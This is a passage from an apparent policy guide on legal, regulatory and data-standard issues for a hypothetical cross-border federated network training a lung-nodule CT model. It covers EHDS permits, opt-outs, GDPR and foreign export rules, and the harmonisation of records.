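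Fees must be proportionate to the cost of making the data available. They can cover the assessment, the preparation of the data and the hospital's own work. The access body gives an estimate before it decides, and an applicant who then withdraws pays only the costs already incurred. Belgian officials told the workshop that an AI project's computing needs, and therefore its fees, are hard to estimate at the application stage. Another participant objected that a single price based on extraction costs favours large drug companies over individual researchers. Member states may choose to offer a discount to university researchers, public bodies and very small firms in the EU.

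### Inside the secure processing environment

The people named in the permit must log in to a secure processing environment to work on the patient records, and the applicant never receives a copy. The environment must record what they do, and the access body must have the environment audited regularly. For this work, the applicant is the controller and the access body is its processor, so the network would need to add these roles to its agreement.

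A secure processing environment designed for statistics may be poorly equipped for imaging. The network would need graphics processors and suitable model-training software there. Scans from routine care seldom come with nodules outlined, so radiologists would also have to mark them inside the environment, and the permit would have to name those radiologists.

The access body reviews anything users want to download and releases only non-personal data. This is simple for a table of results. For a trained model, the access body has to decide whether the parameters reveal anything about the patients, as the network must when it releases the shared model. SHAIPED, a project on developing AI medical devices within the EHDS, told the workshop that practices for exporting models are still underdeveloped.

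Federated training makes the problem harder because a model update leaves each environment in every round. Suppose the invented network trained for 100 rounds in a German and a Finnish environment, and each access body took one working day to review an update. Even if the two bodies worked in parallel, the reviews would add 100 working days, or nearly five months. The bodies would also have to block any update that was personal data.

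An access body could instead approve an automatic export with fixed settings for secure aggregation and noise, and test it beforehand. This seems to be the only practical way to run many training rounds. But the regulation requires a review of the data in each download request, and it does not specify whether approving an automatic process is enough. The network should get an answer before writing the software.

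Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing the work, though the access body may extend this period, for instance for a journal article. The published results must be anonymous. The regulation does not specify whether a user who trained a model must publish the model itself or only a report on its performance. This could affect the software company's business, so the institute should ask the access body to settle it in the permit.

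Users who take personal data out of a secure processing environment, try to re-identify patients or use the data for a forbidden purpose can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The access body can also revoke their permit and bar them from the EHDS for up to five years.

### One application, several decisions

The institute could request German and Finnish scans in a single application through HealthData@EU, the planned infrastructure for cross-border secondary use of health data. HealthData@EU will connect a national contact point in each member state with a central platform run by the Commission. The institute could apply through the German access body, the Finnish one or the Commission's service, and the system would forward the application to each country concerned.

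Each access body still decides on the data in its own country. It may consider the other body's decision, and a permit "may benefit from mutual recognition", but recognition is optional. The German body could therefore approve the nodule project while the Finnish body refused it or asked for more safeguards. At the workshop, one participant asked how countries could move towards mutual recognition, particularly in judging which purposes are allowed.

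Article 76 may offer a shortcut. If registries or databases in several member states form a single network at Union level, they can appoint a coordinator, and the access body in the coordinator's country then decides on applications for the whole network. The German and Finnish hospitals might qualify if they organised their scan collections this way, though it is uncertain whether two hospital archives would count. The rule would not cover the American or Indian hospital.

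On 1 September 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation on HealthData@EU. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) lists it as in preparation, with a consultation that closed on 29 September. The draft sets out the technical and functional framework for cross-border access and specifies a tool that access bodies will use to tell each other about enforcement measures. A user who loses a permit in Germany could therefore not easily hide this in Finland.

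### Timetable and readiness

Article 105 of the regulation, in the text at EU Monitor, sets four main dates for secondary use.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's implementing acts on application forms, secure environments, HealthData@EU, dataset descriptions and quality labels, and for member states to name their access bodies and contact points |
| 26 March 2029 | Applications open for most categories, including patient records and data from medical devices |
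| 26 March 2031 | Genetic and other molecular data, clinical trial data, research cohorts, and data on social, environmental and behavioural factors become available |
| 26 March 2035 | The rules allowing non-EU countries and international organisations to join HealthData@EU start to apply |

Chest CTs from ordinary care fall under the 2029 date. Scans from the Finnish hospital's old lung cancer drug trial would probably have to wait until 2031. Separate duties to exchange images between countries for treatment also start in 2031, but they don't cover access for research.

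TEHDAS2 has written guidance on most of the procedure. Its *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on the procedures and formats* (2025) covers access, and its *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* covers the environments where users will work. Its *Technical specification for health data access bodies* (2026) covers the shared IT infrastructure and includes a test of whether a national system conforms to it. These documents are not binding, but access bodies are likely to follow them where the implementing acts leave gaps.

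National preparations are uneven. The workshop treated Finland and Belgium as pioneers in secondary use. Germany has a data access and coordination office at BfArM, its federal institute for medicines and medical devices. But Cervera de la Cruz, Hazel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving AI Health Innovation through the European Health Data Space* that Germany has repeatedly postponed its electronic patient record because of technical, data protection and security problems. Sweden's representative said that the country's decentralised systems make a single strategy difficult.

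Officials at the workshop also cited limited funding, too few technical experts and unclear rules for using secure environments across borders. They wanted pilot projects involving several countries. The workshop report is evidence of what worries the people building the system, but it does not measure how ready each country is. The nodule network should not make its first model depend on getting a permit in 2029.

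### The patient's opt-out

Patients can opt out of secondary use under the EHDS at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse that decision. An opt-out applies only to permits and requests that an access body approves afterwards. If the institute obtained a ten-year permit in 2030 and a patient opted out in 2031, the institute could keep using that patient's scan until the permit ended. An opt-out has no effect on data in which the patient can no longer be identified.

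Member states may create an exception in national law for public bodies with a public health mandate, other bodies entrusted with public health tasks, and those working for a public authority. They must need the data for public health, policymaking, official statistics or research for important reasons of public interest, and have no timely and effective alternative. A public university hospital might qualify for a national lung cancer study, but the software company would be very unlikely to qualify for testing its own product.

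Opt-outs shrink a training set, but which patients opt out can matter more than how many do. Suppose the institute applies for 20,000 scans, of which 400 show a nodule in lungs scarred by tuberculosis. The table compares four invented situations. The last column gives the margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), if the network used all n remaining scans from this group of 400 to test a model that finds 80% of such nodules.

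| Opt-outs | Scans left | Scarred-lung scans left | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 400 | ±3.9 |
| 5%, spread evenly | 19,000 | 380 | ±4.0 |
| 5%, including half of the scarred-lung patients | 19,000 | 200 | ±5.5 |
| 30%, spread evenly | 14,000 | 280 | ±4.7 |

A 5% opt-out rate concentrated in this group would affect it more than a 30% rate spread evenly across the population. The margin accounts only for chance. If the patients who stayed had milder scarring than those who left, the model would look better than it is, and a larger sample would not correct the error. The institute should therefore ask for the number of opt-outs by age group, sex and region, with small counts suppressed, because it could not tell from a national rate alone where refusals are concentrated.

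Opt-out rates could also change suddenly. VALO, a Nordic project preparing for the EHDS, warned the workshop that many people might opt out if a controversial company gained access to the data, or even if there were a rumour of misuse. It suggested letting patients refuse particular users while still sharing their data with others. That would protect the hospitals' research from a boycott aimed at one company, but each applicant would get a slightly different set of patients, making studies harder to compare.

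The EHDS opt-out does not automatically apply when a hospital uses its own records under a national research law. The German and Finnish hospitals should consider honouring it in that case too. Few patients will know the difference between the two routes, and a patient who opted out but later learns that the nodule project used their records anyway may well feel deceived.

### Central stores or federated training

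It is still undecided whether the EHDS will mainly bring data together or send the analysis to the data. Workshop participants listed "Data moves or federated model" as one of the open points.

Under the standard procedure, a hospital sends its records to the access body, which can combine them with others and place them in a secure environment. For projects in several countries, the Commission may provide one environment for all the data. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues describe the EHDS as pooling data across borders, and see this as an unprecedented resource for medical AI. But a hospital that joined a federated network to keep its scans in-house has reason to worry, because a security failure in a shared environment could expose patients from many hospitals at once.

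The regulation guards well against a permanent archive of everybody's records by confining users to the data in their permit and requiring deletion within six months after the permit expires. The protection is weaker for long projects, because with an extension a copy could remain in the secure processing environment for 20 years.

The regulation also leaves room for federated training. Its preamble favours bringing questions to the data rather than moving it, wherever possible. Member states can designate a hospital as a trusted health data holder if it has its own compliant environment and can assess applications. The hospital has two months to propose a decision, and the access body has two more to make it. The hospital then gives users access in its own environment, so the scans need not go to a central one. If the invented German and Finnish hospitals both obtained this status, they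 could in principle train the nodule model together under EHDS permits.

Workshop participants asked for stronger federated analysis and shared secure environments. The two requests are compatible because federated analysis suits well-equipped hospitals, while a shared environment could serve smaller ones that cannot afford their own. In *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*, the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies expects the EHDS to make data easier to find and provide controlled access to it. Either design could achieve that.

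The default procedure does use central stores, as feared, but the law does not require that design for every project. The choice for the nodule model depends largely on whether access bodies accept automatic exports of updates. If they insist on reviewing each update by hand, a shared environment will be more practical, even though a security failure there would cause a larger loss.

### Applicants from outside the EU

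The American and Indian hospitals will find it much harder to use the EHDS directly. To join HealthData@EU, a country must comply with the EHDS rules and give EU researchers access to its own health data on equivalent terms, and the Commission must formally confirm that it does. Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to get this confirmation soon, because it has separate privacy laws for different sectors and no general law like the GDPR. They expect it would need major legal reform and intensive negotiations.

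Countries outside the EU can join HealthData@EU from 2035, but Article 91 contains another route that does not depend on that date. If the Commission decides that a country gives EU applicants access under conditions no more restrictive than those of the EHDS, applicants from that country become eligible without their country joining. An American hospital could therefore, in theory, apply from March 2029. In practice this route would be hard to use, because the United States would have to offer comparable access and has no national body that could grant it.

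Cervera de la Cruz and colleagues recommend working with an EU institution or setting up an EU subsidiary, which could apply to an access body itself. In the invented network, the German institute is a suitable partner. It could apply for European scans, use them to improve the shared model, and give the improved model to the American and Indian hospitals if it is anonymous. The institute could not simply add American researchers to the permit and let them log in from the United States, because that could be a transfer of personal data under the GDPR.

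Even anonymous results may face restrictions on leaving the EU. The EHDS treats some non-personal health data as highly sensitive if sending them outside the EU creates a risk of re-identification by unusual means, for example because they concern very few people. The Commission can set special conditions for these data. A model trained on thousands of ordinary chest CTs is less likely to be affected than one for a rare lung disease, but the institute should check before promising either hospital a copy.

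### What the German and Finnish members can do now

The two hypothetical European hospitals can begin federated training under the research laws that already apply to them. The EHDS does not require them to wait, and its Article 1(8) should let them continue under their own agreement after March 2029.

If they want more Finnish scans before then, they can apply to Findata, the Finnish permit authority. Germany has no single route to CT scans from all its hospitals. BfArM's research data centre supplies billing data from statutory health insurers, which include diagnoses but no images, so the institute would have to negotiate with each German hospital.

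Both hospitals can start describing their scan collections in the HealthDCAT-AP format, and they should agree on what to list as one dataset. They could also ask their national authorities whether trusted-holder status will be available. A trial export of an old model from a secure environment would be particularly useful, because it would show what evidence the reviewers want before the network spends months on training.

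## Moving data, model updates and models across national borders

A hospital can be allowed to use its patients' records at home but not to send them abroad. The GDPR restricts exports of personal data to protect the people it describes, and American and Chinese rules add restrictions to protect national security. In the hypothetical nodule network, data can move freely between Germany and Finland. The European hospitals can send personal data to the American and Indian hospitals if they sign standard contracts and assess the risks. No law bars any of the planned flows outright, but that could change if a hospital in Shanghai joined.

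### What counts as a transfer

The GDPR regulates transfers without defining them. EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) set three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The exporter is a controller or processor whose use of the data falls under the GDPR.
- The exporter sends personal data to another controller or processor, or makes the data available to it.
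- The recipient is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or is an international organisation.

A hospital can transfer data without sending a file. If a radiologist at an American hospital views a scan on screen that is stored in Helsinki, the Finnish hospital has made a transfer. Storing scans with a cloud company outside the European Economic Area also counts. But a radiologist from the Finnish hospital who opens the same scan on a laptop at a conference in Chicago causes no transfer, because the scan stays within one organisation.

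Remote inference can involve a transfer in either direction. If the software company runs the nodule model on a server in the United States, every scan that the German hospital sends there is a transfer. If the server is in Germany and the Indian hospital sends it a scan, returning the finding is a transfer under the GDPR, but receiving the scan is not. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Updated EU data transfers guidance* lists this case among the EDPB's examples, in which a processor in the EU makes a transfer when it sends foreign patients' data "home".

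The same conditions apply to a model update. If it is still personal data, sending it outside the area triggers the transfer rules, however little it reveals, so the coordinator's location matters. The invented institute is in Germany, so the German and Finnish updates never leave the EU. Over 100 rounds, the institute sends only the combined model to the American and Indian hospitals, 200 times in all. If the institute were in Boston, the two European hospitals would send 200 individual updates to the United States, which can reveal more about their patients than the combined model.

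It is unclear whether the SRB ruling narrows these rules. The American hospital may have no realistic way to identify a Finnish patient from the combined model, which would make the model anonymous for that hospital. But no court has decided whether the transfer rules cover a file that is personal data for the exporter and anonymous for the recipient. The EDPB's recommendations on supplementary measures, which predate the ruling, treat sending pseudonymised data abroad as a transfer. The network should likewise apply the transfer rules to any item that the exporter cannot itself show to be anonymous, because a contract is a much smaller burden than an unlawful export.

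### Adequacy decisions

Lawyers first check for an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. If there is one, the exporter needs no further safeguard. The list in the EDPB's *International data transfers* includes Israel, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but not India or China. The British decision was due to expire in December 2025, but the Commission renewed it that month until 27 December 2031. A British hospital could therefore receive Finnish scans almost as easily as a German hospital could.

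The decision on the United States covers only organisations that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and publicly commit to its privacy principles. The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). A notice in the Federal Register (2026) limits participation to organisations under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Department of Transportation or a comparable body.

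Many American hospitals probably cannot join the framework because they are non-profits, and the FTC has no jurisdiction over most non-profits, according to an older guide from the US Department of Commerce. An American software company could join, so the German hospital might be able to send scans to that company under the framework, but not to the American hospital in its own network.

Two disputes threaten the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. In one, Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework's adequacy decision. He lost on 3 September 2025 and appealed to the Court of Justice. He argues in *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) that the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, is not an independent tribunal established by law. He also objects that American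 intelligence agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and that the president can secretly update the permitted objectives. The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026.

The other dispute concerns the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the privacy group noyb counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC and argues that EU treaty law requires independent oversight. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the decision. Duball reports that American and Commission officials said at a conference in November that the framework was not in danger, and that the American official stressed that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises.

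That reply does not address noyb's main point, because an authority can work well without being independent. But noyb's claim that the framework "has just collapsed" is premature, because the framework remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it.

If the framework fell because of the FTC, the American hospital in the hypothetical network would lose a tool that it probably cannot use anyway. But if Latombe won on surveillance, the ruling would also weaken standard contracts, since anyone relying on them must assess the same American laws and remedies.

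### Standard contracts and the risk assessment

Without an adequacy decision, the parties usually rely on the standard contractual clauses, a contract text the Commission adopted in June 2021. They pick the version that matches their roles. The institute would sign the controller-to-controller version with the American and Indian hospitals. A European hospital would sign the controller-to-processor version with a company that reads its scans abroad. A German company that returns findings to the Indian hospital would use the processor-to-controller version.

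More than two parties can sign the clauses, so the network can attach them to its framework agreement and let new members sign on later. Patients can enforce many of the clauses themselves and claim compensation if someone breaches them.

Besides signing the contract, exporters must check whether the law or practice of the recipient's country undermines it, chiefly by giving the authorities access to the data. The Court of Justice made exporters responsible for this check in its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment. They record their conclusions in a transfer impact assessment. For each country, the hypothetical network would describe what it sends, who could demand it, whether the recipient could resist the demand, and what the authority would actually obtain.

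Federated learning helps most with the last of these. An Indian authority that demanded data from the Indian hospital could obtain the combined model, but not the Finnish scans. The network still has to write the assessment, but it can make a much stronger case in it.

If the assessment finds a problem, the exporter must add protection. The EDPB accepts strong encryption if the keys stay with the exporter or with a trusted body in the European Economic Area or an adequate country. This works for a backup, but a foreign server cannot detect nodules in a scan it cannot decrypt. Pseudonymisation can also be enough if the exporter alone holds the key and the foreign authorities could not identify patients from other information. That is harder to show for a chest CT than for a table of blood results.

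### Certification and the narrow exceptions

Under certification, an approved body would certify the foreign recipient, which would also make binding commitments to protect the data. This could suit a network with many small members, but the EDPB's guide describes certification as still under development. Binding corporate rules are available only within a group of companies, so they might serve an international hospital chain but not four independent hospitals.

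The exceptions for particular situations in Article 49 of the GDPR suit individual patients better than joint training. If a German patient collapses in Mumbai and cannot consent, the German hospital can send earlier scans to protect the patient's vital interests. A patient who wants an opinion from a specialist in the United States can explicitly consent to the transfer after learning about the risks.

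An exporter that cannot use any other exception may rely on its compelling legitimate interests, but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. A hundred training rounds on thousands of scans would fail both conditions. The exporter must also inform the data protection authority. The EDPB treats all these exceptions as a last resort, so the network should not plan its routine work around them.

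### American limits on exports

HIPAA has no separate restriction on sending health information abroad. A newer Department of Justice rule, 28 CFR Part 202, does restrict some exports. It took effect on 8 April 2025, and eCFR's *Title 28* still included it in July 2026. The rule concerns access by six "countries of concern" and by "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries. CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists the six countries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba.

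The rule applies to bulk data. Section 202.205, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, sets these thresholds among others:

| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 US persons |
| Other "omic" data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |

The count covers the preceding 12 months and adds up all transactions between the same American and foreign parties. Suppose the American hospital gave a Chinese partner 3,000 patients' scans in spring and 8,000 other patients' scans in autumn. Each delivery would be below the threshold, but together they would exceed it. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) notes that some thresholds are low for "bulk" data. A mixed data set can also be subject to the lowest threshold that applies to any of its parts, so the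 rule would cover the spring delivery if it also included the tumour genomes of 150 patients.

Part 202 covers data in any format, including anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified and encrypted data. If the American hospital stripped 11,000 scans of every identifier on the Safe Harbor list, HIPAA would no longer cover them, but they would still be bulk health data under Part 202.

Above the thresholds, the rules depend on the type of transaction. An American hospital may not sell or license the data to a covered person, or make a similar commercial deal. It may give a covered person access under an employment, vendor or investment agreement if it meets federal security requirements, but not if the data are bulk genomic data. Unpaid research cooperation does not fit easily into any of these categories, and some federally funded research is exempt. A network that licenses its model and shares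 the income would find it harder to argue that its data exchange is non-commercial.

The rule has no separate category for model parameters, but one of its examples covers a similar case. In it, a company trains a chatbot on Americans' health data and licenses it to covered persons. The licence is a prohibited transaction if the company knows or should know that users can extract the training data. By this reasoning, a nodule detector should be acceptable if users cannot extract its training data, and the network could use its leakage tests as evidence.

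Data held by the government face tighter limits. Since April 2025, the National Institutes of Health has denied institutions in the same six countries access to its controlled-access repositories, which hold much of America's publicly funded genetic research data. This restriction applies regardless of the number of patients. If the American hospital wants to train on such data, it should check whether the terms of access also restrict sharing the resulting model.

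### Chinese and Indian rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law treats health data as sensitive. Under rules from March 2024, a hospital that exports sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people in a calendar year must file a standard contract with the authorities or obtain certification. For 10,000 people or more, it needs a government security assessment. Operators of infrastructure that the state considers critical need the assessment regardless of the number of people. If the hospital relies on consent, the patient must also consent separately to the export.

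China has separate rules for human genetic resources. Before a Chinese hospital gives genetic information to a foreign organisation, it must report to the health authority and submit a backup copy. Some exports, such as exome or genome sequences from more than 500 people, also need a security review. The 2023 implementing rules exclude clinical data and images from the definition of genetic information, so these requirements apply to a tumour genome but not to a chest CT.

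On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters must register listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A standard nodule detector trained by a published method may well fall outside the controls, but a Chinese member of the network would have to check.

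The Chinese draft restricts the export of listed models but lets foreign users query them where they are. This reverses the usual position under the GDPR, where a hospital can freely export an anonymous model, but sending a patient's scan to a foreign server counts as a transfer.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act generally allows data exports, but section 16 lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. That power starts with the Act's other main provisions in May 2027. The government can also set conditions on making data available to foreign states and bodies they control, which could matter if a partner hospital is state-owned. Until May 2027, the 2011 rules allow a private hospital to send medical records abroad if the recipient provides the same level of protection and the patient has consented, or if a contract with the patient makes the transfer necessary.

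### The claim that sending only parameters satisfies every law

Developers sometimes argue that a network complies with every country's law as long as only model parameters cross the border. Liu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) make this claim unusually clearly in *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks*. They trained a model to predict daily Covid-19 cases, using one training computer each in Portugal, Macau and the Chinese province of Guangdong, and a coordinating server in Lisbon.

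Every site sent the server a model of about 200 kilobytes in each of 200 rounds. Over the whole run, each site sent 40 megabytes and received 80 megabytes. The training data were daily case totals for 411 days in each region, 1,233 numbers in all. Portugal's Omicron wave came earlier, so the model could learn from it before the large outbreaks in Macau and Guangdong.

For forecasts one day ahead, the federated model's average error was 0.028 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.240 for models that each region trained alone and 0.030 for a model trained on pooled data. Seven days ahead, its error was 0.144, worse than the pooled model's 0.120 but better than the local models' 0.254. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the training round with the lowest loss, which may understate the federated model's error. They also did not compare their model with simpler forecasting methods.

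The researchers state that the design "ensures compliance with data protection regulations in all participating countries", but the experiment cannot support this. The case totals were already public and identified nobody, so the GDPR would not have restricted sending the whole spreadsheet to Macau. The study was exempt from ethics review for the same reason. The researchers pooled the data to produce their benchmark, and they describe the experiment as a controlled testbed, not a case in which pooling was impossible.

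Liu and colleagues show that institutions in Portugal and China can train a model together over ordinary internet connections, and that data from an early outbreak in one place can improve forecasts elsewhere. Their study does not settle what would happen with patient records. An update calculated from Portuguese chest CTs might be personal data, and sending the combined model to Macau could then count as a transfer of that data. The researchers note that updates can leak sensitive information.

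Laws that don't concern privacy can also restrict the transfer of models. China's draft controls apply to AI technology itself, so they may cover a network that sends only a model. Exchanging parameters reduces the amount of personal data that leaves a country, often greatly, but the network still has to check the law for each item it sends and each route.

### Regional and global networks

Peltonen and Chomutare expect networks to stay regional, and Scott (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework*, a policy analysis for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He predicts that companies will increasingly have to keep European data separate from other data, and advises them to invest in federated systems. He also expects standard contracts to become harder to use as regulators take more control of sensitive data.

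No provision of the GDPR, the AI Act or the European Health Data Space forbids a data set merely because its patients come from different continents. A hospital can contribute to such a data set if it has a legal ground, standard contractual clauses and a sound risk assessment. Scott therefore overstates the current law when he writes that mixing EU and non-EU health data "will inevitably breach" at least one of the three. Later in the same analysis, he accepts that transfers of EU health data to the United States are currently permissible. He is more persuasive on costs, since companies may prefer separate systems if every transfer needs a contract, an assessment and a fallback plan.

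Existing networks show that global cooperation is possible for at least some exchanges, but they are weaker evidence that permanent joint training would work. OHDSI's researchers mostly receive totals, the FeTS brain tumour project was a research study, Mayo Clinic's customers work on de-identified records, and BloodCounts! was still waiting for approvals for live training.

Networks will therefore probably share counts and finished models globally, but share model updates and patient scans within smaller groups of countries. These countries need not be neighbours, since adequacy decisions make it easier for a German hospital to send patient data to Japan or South Korea than to a non-profit hospital in the United States.

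### Routes in the example network

The table applies these rules to the four invented hospitals. "Free" means no border rule restricts the item, but the exporter still needs the ordinary permission to use and disclose the data.

| Item | Germany ↔ Finland | EU → US or India | US → EU or India | India → EU or US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts checked for disclosure risks | Free | Free | Free | Free |
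| Coded scans, and updates or models that are still personal data | Free | Conditional: standard clauses and a risk assessment | Free up to 10,000 patients; above that, a commercial deal must ban resale to countries of concern | Conditional: consent and equal protection; from May 2027, free unless India restricts the destination |
| Model that tests show to be anonymous | Free | Free | Free | Free |
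| One patient's scan for remote inference | Free | Conditional: the EU-US framework if the recipient belongs to it, otherwise standard clauses or, occasionally, explicit consent | Free | Conditional, as for coded scans |

Suppose a hospital in Shanghai joins. The combined model that the institute sends there includes what the American hospital contributed, so the American hospital can no longer treat Germany as the final destination of its updates.

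| Item | EU → Shanghai | US → Shanghai, directly or through Germany | Shanghai → Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts checked for disclosure risks | Free | Free | Free |
| Coded scans, and updates or models that are still personal data | Conditional, and hard to justify | Free up to 10,000 patients; above that, barred if sold or licensed | Conditional: filed contract or certification below 10,000 people a year, otherwise a security assessment |
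| Model that tests show to be anonymous | Free | Free if users cannot extract the training data | Free unless the AI export list covers it |
| Genomic data, if the network adds them | Conditional, and hard to justify | Barred above 100 patients in any transaction the rule covers | Conditional: report to the health authority, and sometimes a security review |

The European entry is "hard to justify" because the risk assessment must account for the Chinese authorities' wide powers to demand data. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because the company, which had used standard clauses, had not shown that European users' data were adequately protected when its staff in China accessed them remotely. A combined nodule model exposes far less than user accounts do, but the decision shows how closely a regulator may examine the assessment. The Indian hospital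 would also have to monitor whether its government puts China on the restricted list.

The institute could train a separate version for Shanghai without the American contribution. In the earlier averaging example, the parameter would then be about 0.53 instead of 0.55, before adding Shanghai's own value. This would keep American data out of China, but the network would have to train, test and maintain two models.

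A simpler first step would be to give the Shanghai hospital the finished model, once tests show it is anonymous. The hospital could try it on its own patients and send back only accuracy figures. If the model missed too many nodules, the hospital could train it further on local scans and keep the new version in China.

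## Making records and images compatible between hospitals

Even when a hospital has every permission it needs to send a scan abroad, the receiving software may fail to open the file or, worse, may misread it. Federated learning makes such mistakes hard to notice because each hospital trains on records that nobody else can see. In the hypothetical nodule network, the Finnish hospital's parameters could look ordinary to the coordinator even if the training program had misread every blood test there.

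No single standard prevents this, so networks combine several.

| Standard | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HL7 FHIR | Divides a record into small units, such as one test result, and defines how software requests and sends them over the web | Hospitals can often fill a field with a local code or plain text, or leave it empty |
| DICOM and DICOMweb | DICOM stores an image with details of the scan; DICOMweb lets software fetch it over the web | Scanner settings, image quality and the way radiologists mark findings |
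| LOINC, SNOMED CT and ICD | Provide codes for tests (LOINC), for clinical findings and procedures (SNOMED CT), and for diagnoses in statistics and billing (ICD) | Whether two hospitals choose the same code for the same thing |
| OMOP | Puts every hospital's records into the same tables and vocabulary, so that one query runs everywhere | Information without a matching code; the core tables hold no images |
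| HealthDCAT-AP | Describes a dataset in a catalogue | Whether the records inside are comparable with anyone else's |
| IHE profiles for AI | Define how hospital systems request an AI analysis and store the finding | Whether the finding is correct |

HL7 is a standards organisation, and OMOP is the common data model that OHDSI and EHDEN use. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) specifies how to combine existing standards for a particular task.

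Information can be lost even when everybody codes correctly. The American version of ICD-10 has a code for a single lung nodule, R91.1. The German version has only R91, which covers all abnormal findings on lung imaging. The hypothetical American hospital can convert its code to R91, but an R91 in a German record doesn't show whether the patient had a nodule. To find its nodule patients, the German hospital would have to search the radiology reports.

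### One blood test from two hospitals

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly, and hospitals often measure it before a CT scan with contrast agent. Suppose the invented network wants to use it in a second model. The American hospital reports 1.2 mg/dL for one patient, and the Finnish hospital reports 106 µmol/L for another. The two results are equal:

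1.2 mg/dL × 88.4 = 106 µmol/L

| Step | American hospital | Finnish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Local entry | CREAT 1.2 | Krea 106 |
| Unit | mg/dL | µmol/L |
| LOINC code | 2160-0 (mass per volume) | 14682-9 (moles per volume) |
| Common form | Creatinine, 106 µmol/L | Creatinine, 106 µmol/L |

Both LOINC codes are correct, but they differ, so a search for one would miss the other hospital's results. OMOP has a field for the unit but does not convert the value, so the network has to choose a common unit and write the conversion itself.

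If the unit gets lost, federated averaging spreads the error to every hospital in the network. A simple model might multiply creatinine by a parameter and add the result to a risk score. If each µmol/L really adds 0.01, the Finnish hospital would arrive at a parameter of 0.01, while the American hospital, training on mg/dL, would arrive at 0.884 for the same relationship. With 2,000 Finnish and 3,000 American patients, the weighted mean is 0.534. The American patient's creatinine would then add 0.64 to the score instead of 1.06, and the identical Finnish result would add about 57.

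A range check would catch this, because hardly any adult has a creatinine of 106 mg/dL. It works less well for haemoglobin, because a value of 8.7 is normal in mmol/L but means anaemia in g/dL. Each hospital could also rescale its own values to the same average and spread before training. That would remove the unit problem but hide a real difference if the Indian hospital's patients had weaker kidneys.

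Missing units are common. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements in a very large nationally pooled electronic health record (EHR) dataset* (Bradwell and colleagues, 2022) describes work on an American Covid-19 database that holds records from 55 institutions in OMOP format. Units were missing from 41% of contributors' records. The researchers converted 88.1% of the values that had units into common ones. For 78.2% of the records without units, they inferred the unit by comparing the values with those from other institutions. This comparison required having all the records in one place. A federated network would have to exchange summaries instead, such as each hospital's median and range for every test.

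### What gets lost in conversion

Fröhlich and colleagues consider it essential that members of a federated network convert their records to a model such as OMOP, but they describe the work as complex, slow and error-prone. They also ask what should happen to valuable local information that has no standard equivalent. OMOP can keep the original code beside the standard one, but if there is no match, the standard code is set to zero and an ordinary query skips the record without warning. A hospital could therefore convert 97% of its diagnosis records and still have queries miss most of its nodule cases, if the records with its local nodule code were in the remaining 3%.

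In *Using the Data Quality Dashboard to Improve the EHDEN Network* (2021), Blacketer and colleagues followed 15 EHDEN partner institutions in ten countries that ran a standard set of automated checks at least twice while converting their data. Every institution improved between its first and last run, though some improvement was to be expected because the institutions were repairing the faults that the checks had flagged. The checks were very good at finding departures from OMOP's rules but did less to correct missing or implausible values. A good score shows that a database has the right structure, but a given variable may still be unfit for a particular study.

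Much of the information that networks want is not recorded in coded form. Januário (2026), in *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange*, combined trials involving organisations in Hungary, Portugal, Greece and Slovakia with surveys on how institutions record the fields of the planned European exchange format. The surveys drew 30 valid responses. Institutions held 46% of patient summary fields in structured form, 35% of laboratory report fields and 28% of hospital discharge report fields. Up to 40% of the laboratory fields were free text.

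Countries that shared a vocabulary did not always use the same codes either. For diabetes care, Januário found 57 LOINC codes in use in Hungary and 26 in Portugal, with only 14 in common. Thirty responses are too few to rank countries, and the study did not cover imaging. But the low figures for laboratory reports suggest that even blood test results are not easy to make compatible.

### Two valid CT scans

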